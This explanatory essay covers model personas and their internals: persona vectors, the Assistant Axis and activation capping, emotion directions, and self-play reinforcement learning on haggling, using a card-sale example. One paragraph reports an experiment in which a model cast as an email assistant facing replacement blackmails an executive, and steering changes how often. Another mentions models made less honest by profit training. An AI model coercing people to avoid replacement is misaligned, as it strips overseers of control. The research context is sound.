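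Giving a model a character to play doesn't remove its default behaviour. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played the characters of forty books and scripts. The characters stayed recognisable, but the stories moved away from the originals. The models' default behaviour already included most of what the personas required, and where the two differed, it limited what a character did.

These results show that the weights affect the text, but not how. To study how, researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to traits or characters, and shift the activations along them.

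### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to Lu and colleagues in *The Assistant Axis*, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They extracted a direction for each trait, such as sycophancy, from a description of it. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over text that shows the trait and subtract the average over text that doesn't. Researchers can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point in that direction, or steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, as Kim and colleagues did with their surprise feature.

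Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, using five prompts for each role and the same 240 questions throughout. They kept the answers in which the role was recognizable and averaged the activations to get vectors for the roles. The direction along which these vectors varied most was nearly the same in all three models, with characters like ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles that the models fully played.

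A tough seller persona is probably some distance from the Assistant persona. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the Assistant include "diplomatic", "generous" and "patient", while "petty" is among the furthest. If Bev moved back towards the Assistant, she might start accepting prices that are too low, though the researchers didn't test negotiations.

When Qwen 3 32B was told to be a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it said it prayed to the god of the code. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role.

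A variant called activation capping intervenes only when the model's activation falls below a threshold along the axis. If h is the activation, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the threshold, it replaces h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0). With a threshold of 5, an activation that measures 3 along the axis gets 2v added to it, and one that measures 7 stays as it is. Capping reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' combined scores on four tests of ability. But a cap that stopped Bev from threatening Owen might also make her less stubborn about the price.

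The conversation can also move a model along the axis. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who helped with insider trading. As the user asked for practical explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

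In agents mode, Owen's lines often reach Bev as user messages, so he might be able to soften her bargaining position by asking how card grading works. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in current systems.

### How one context holds two characters

In script mode, Bev and Owen share both the weights and the context, so the model needs a way to keep her $20 separate from his $40. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for stories in which the characters don't know what the others have done. The model gives every character, object and state a marker for its order of appearance, and links the markers that belong together. To answer a question about what one character, Bob, believes about an object, the model uses the markers for Bob and the object to find the marker for the right state, then uses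 that marker to retrieve the word for the state.

If models handle price limits in the same way, the name "Bev" serves partly as an address for looking up her $20 limit. Bev would have her own information but no separate part of the network.

Experiments on emotions also suggest that a model uses the same internal representations for different characters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so the model could represent both speakers' emotions separately. Neither set was tied to a particular character, since the results were much the same whether the speakers were a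 human and an Assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

When Bev is speaking, her anger would use the current-speaker directions and Owen's would use the others, and they would swap on his turn. The researchers also looked for a direction that tracked a character's emotion even when it wasn't affecting the text. A classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, but in ordinary documents it responded to little that was recognisably emotional. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. A lasting emotional state might still exist in a form this method can't detect, or the model might retrieve the emotion from earlier text when needed.

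How a user sets up the sale may matter too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares the Assistant, four roleplayed personas and characters in written stories inside Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. The roleplayed personas shared an "immersive state" that the story characters lacked. A Bev who speaks for herself in agents mode may therefore differ internally from a scripted Bev, even if they say the same words. A direction that makes one stubborn might not work on the other.

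### Whether "your cautious side" speaks for the model's caution

Suppose a user has £10,000 and asks a model to let "your cautious side" and "your bold side" negotiate over how much to invest in a friend's café. The cautious side wants to keep at least £6,000 in the bank, and the bold side wants to keep only £2,000.

The cautious side is a persona that the model wrote on request, and its figure of £6,000 may come from what cautious people say in the training text. The model may well also have an internal tendency towards caution, such as a direction that makes safe recommendations more likely, but the persona represents that tendency only if changing the tendency changes what the persona demands.

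To test this, a researcher could find a direction for caution using ordinary questions about risk, with no voices involved, and check that steering along it changes the model's plain advice. They would then run the café negotiation many times with and without steering, and record the smallest sum the cautious side would accept.

A higher sum wouldn't be enough, because steering might make every cautious character more demanding. The same negotiation should therefore be run with another person's cautious side, such as Owen's. The results in the table are invented.

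| Voice | No steering | Steering, if the voice speaks for the model | Steering, if all cautious voices change | Steering, if the voice is a stock character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your cautious side" | £6,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 |
| "Owen's cautious side" | £6,000 | £6,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 |

Only the first of the three steering results would link the voice specifically to the model's own caution. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned to give more cautious advice would also help, since steering during the negotiation could affect the voice's wording directly.

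Some evidence suggests a voice could pass. Lu and colleagues mention work by Betley and others in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned through fine-tuning, without seeing any examples of it. Another group reproduced this with a single steering vector.

*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), the closest experiment with negotiators, is less encouraging. It reports that steering changed how often buyers thanked the seller, apologised or made requests indirectly. When only one side was steered, each agent's language reflected its own steering. Neither the agreement rate nor the price differed significantly, but the agreement rates appear to have been only about 4 to 7 per cent, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on deals. Still, a cautious side that sounded more worried but asked for the same £6,000 would fail the test.

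Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's stated preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Adding a "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. This may have made the activities look better or worse without changing the criteria Claude used to judge them.

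They also tested an earlier version of the model as Alex, an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. In one such scenario, it did so 22 per cent of the time without steering. Across the scenarios, steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it much rarer. Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat, so an internal direction can affect how hard a character pushes. Alex never claimed to speak for the model's desperation. In one transcript, its threat was carefully professional while the "desperate" direction was highly active, so a voice's tone is a poor guide to what is driving it.

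### When one model learns from both sides

Bev's sale changes only the context, but training on negotiations can change the weights as well.

Suppose a developer wants to raise Bev's average gain. The probability P of a whole negotiation is the product of its lines' probabilities, so log P is a sum with one term for each line. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to adjust the weights to increase a quantity fastest. Because ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of Bev's average gain is the average, over many negotiations, of her gain multiplied by the sum of the gradients of the lines' log-probabilities. If Bev and Owen had separate weights, each persona's lines would contribute only to the update of that persona's weights.

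Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, train one set of weights to play both sides by keeping these two terms and adding them:

update = average of (R_S × G_S + R_B × G_B)

R_S and R_B are the seller's and buyer's rewards. G_S and G_B are the sums of the log-probability gradients for the seller's and buyer's lines, respectively. Each side's reward therefore directly affects only that side's lines.

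If the card sells for $35, Bev gains $15 and Owen gains $5. Using those numbers as rewards would make both sides' lines more likely, including Owen's decision to pay $35. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the side's average reward so far. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible lines add up to 1, but it makes individual updates less noisy. With a baseline of 10 for each side, the update is 5G_S − 5G_B, which makes Bev's lines more likely and Owen's less likely.

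Training thus adjusts the same weights so that the model asks for $35 as a seller and resists that price as a buyer. It can do both because the prompt specifies which side it is playing. But the two updates can interfere. If Bev and Owen both said "Fine by me", the update making that phrase more likely in her line would partly cancel the one making it less likely in his.

Liu and colleagues used this method on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. They kept a separate baseline for each side of each game. Without these baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. With them, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, so playing the games changed the model's behaviour well outside the games. But the rewards always added up to zero, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser,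 so training couldn't reward both sides for a trade that benefited both, such as the card sale.

A developer could instead reward the whole script by the joint gain, which is 15 + 5 = 20 at $35 and 5 + 15 = 20 at $25. If the model agrees on each price some of the time, this reward doesn't, on average, push it towards either one. It does push the model towards agreement. If a quarter of the sales fail, the average reward is 15, so each deal gets a push of +5 and each failure a push of −15. The model might learn to avoid opening prices that make the other side walk away, but not to favour either side in the final price.

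The joint gain also doesn't account for Owen's limit. At $45, Bev gains $25 and Owen loses $5, so the joint gain is still $20. A model trained this way could learn to write friendly sales in which one character regularly agrees to a bad deal.

### Training a model to haggle

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. Each model played the buyer in some negotiations and the seller in others, so each negotiation supplied only one of the two terms in the update above. The researchers chose a fixed opponent partly because two models that learn together can develop strange behavior.

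In the second stage, the trainee ran each negotiation eight times, and the average reward of those runs was the baseline. The reward included up to 1 point for the trainee's share of the surplus and up to 1.5 points for well-formed actions and consistent offers. The researchers tested the models before training and after each stage, in 19,200 negotiations altogether. The results below are from negotiations with GPT-4.1.

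| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate when a worthwhile deal existed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's rate of bad deals when no price suited both sides | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Based on its shares, the 8B buyer would pay about $35.50 for the card at first, $31.80 after imitation, and $35.90 after reinforcement. Imitation taught the models to hold out for better prices, and reinforcement mostly undid that.

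Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The surplus part of the reward was 0 both for a model that walked away and for one that accepted a price worse than its own limit. If Bev sold the card for $15, $5 below her limit, that part of her reward would be 0 instead of −5, the same as if she had kept the card. A poor but acceptable deal earned a higher reward than walking away, so the models learned to close deals.

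This probably explains the bad deals, but it can't fully explain the 8B buyer. After imitation, the buyer made a deal about 70 per cent of the time, so its average gain, counting failures as zero, was about 28 per cent of the surplus. After reinforcement, the average can't have been above 20.4 per cent even if every negotiation ended in a deal, so the buyer got worse at something the reward measured. Perhaps the points for format and consistency mattered more, or the training was unstable.

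The imitation stage shows more clearly how training on text can change the weights. The models also did better against o3-mini, which was not used in their training. With the cheapest fifth of products, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent. The models seem to have learned to scale their offers to the goods' value rather than memorising prices from DeepSeek-R1's deals.

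Such training could also change a model's character more broadly. For instance, Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models became less honest when trained to make a profit. Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors can detect trait changes after fine-tuning, so a developer could use them to check whether a model that learned to bluff about trading cards had also become less honest with users.

### Whether a deal can bind later behaviour

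A deal can affect what a model does later if the terms stay in the context or a program enforces them. The weights can make a model more likely to follow the terms it reads, but they can't contain a deal that the characters made after training ended.

Training a model on the transcript of a deal wouldn't necessarily teach it to follow the deal. A model trained on the trade between Priya's delegates might get better at writing such agreements and still tell Priya to spend Loyalty's Saturdays fundraising. To teach it to follow them, a developer would have to include her later questions about the Saturdays in training and lower the reward when the advice broke the deal. The model might then learn to honour agreements in general, as long as it could read them.

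A particular deal could also end up in the weights if the developer kept training the model to follow the deal's terms. To test this, a developer could train two copies on the same negotiations but with opposite terms, reward each copy for keeping its own terms, and then ask both about Priya's Saturdays without mentioning the deal. If their advice differed in line with the terms, the deal would be affecting behaviour without a written record. But the developer's rewards would have put it there, and more training could remove it without either delegate's consent.
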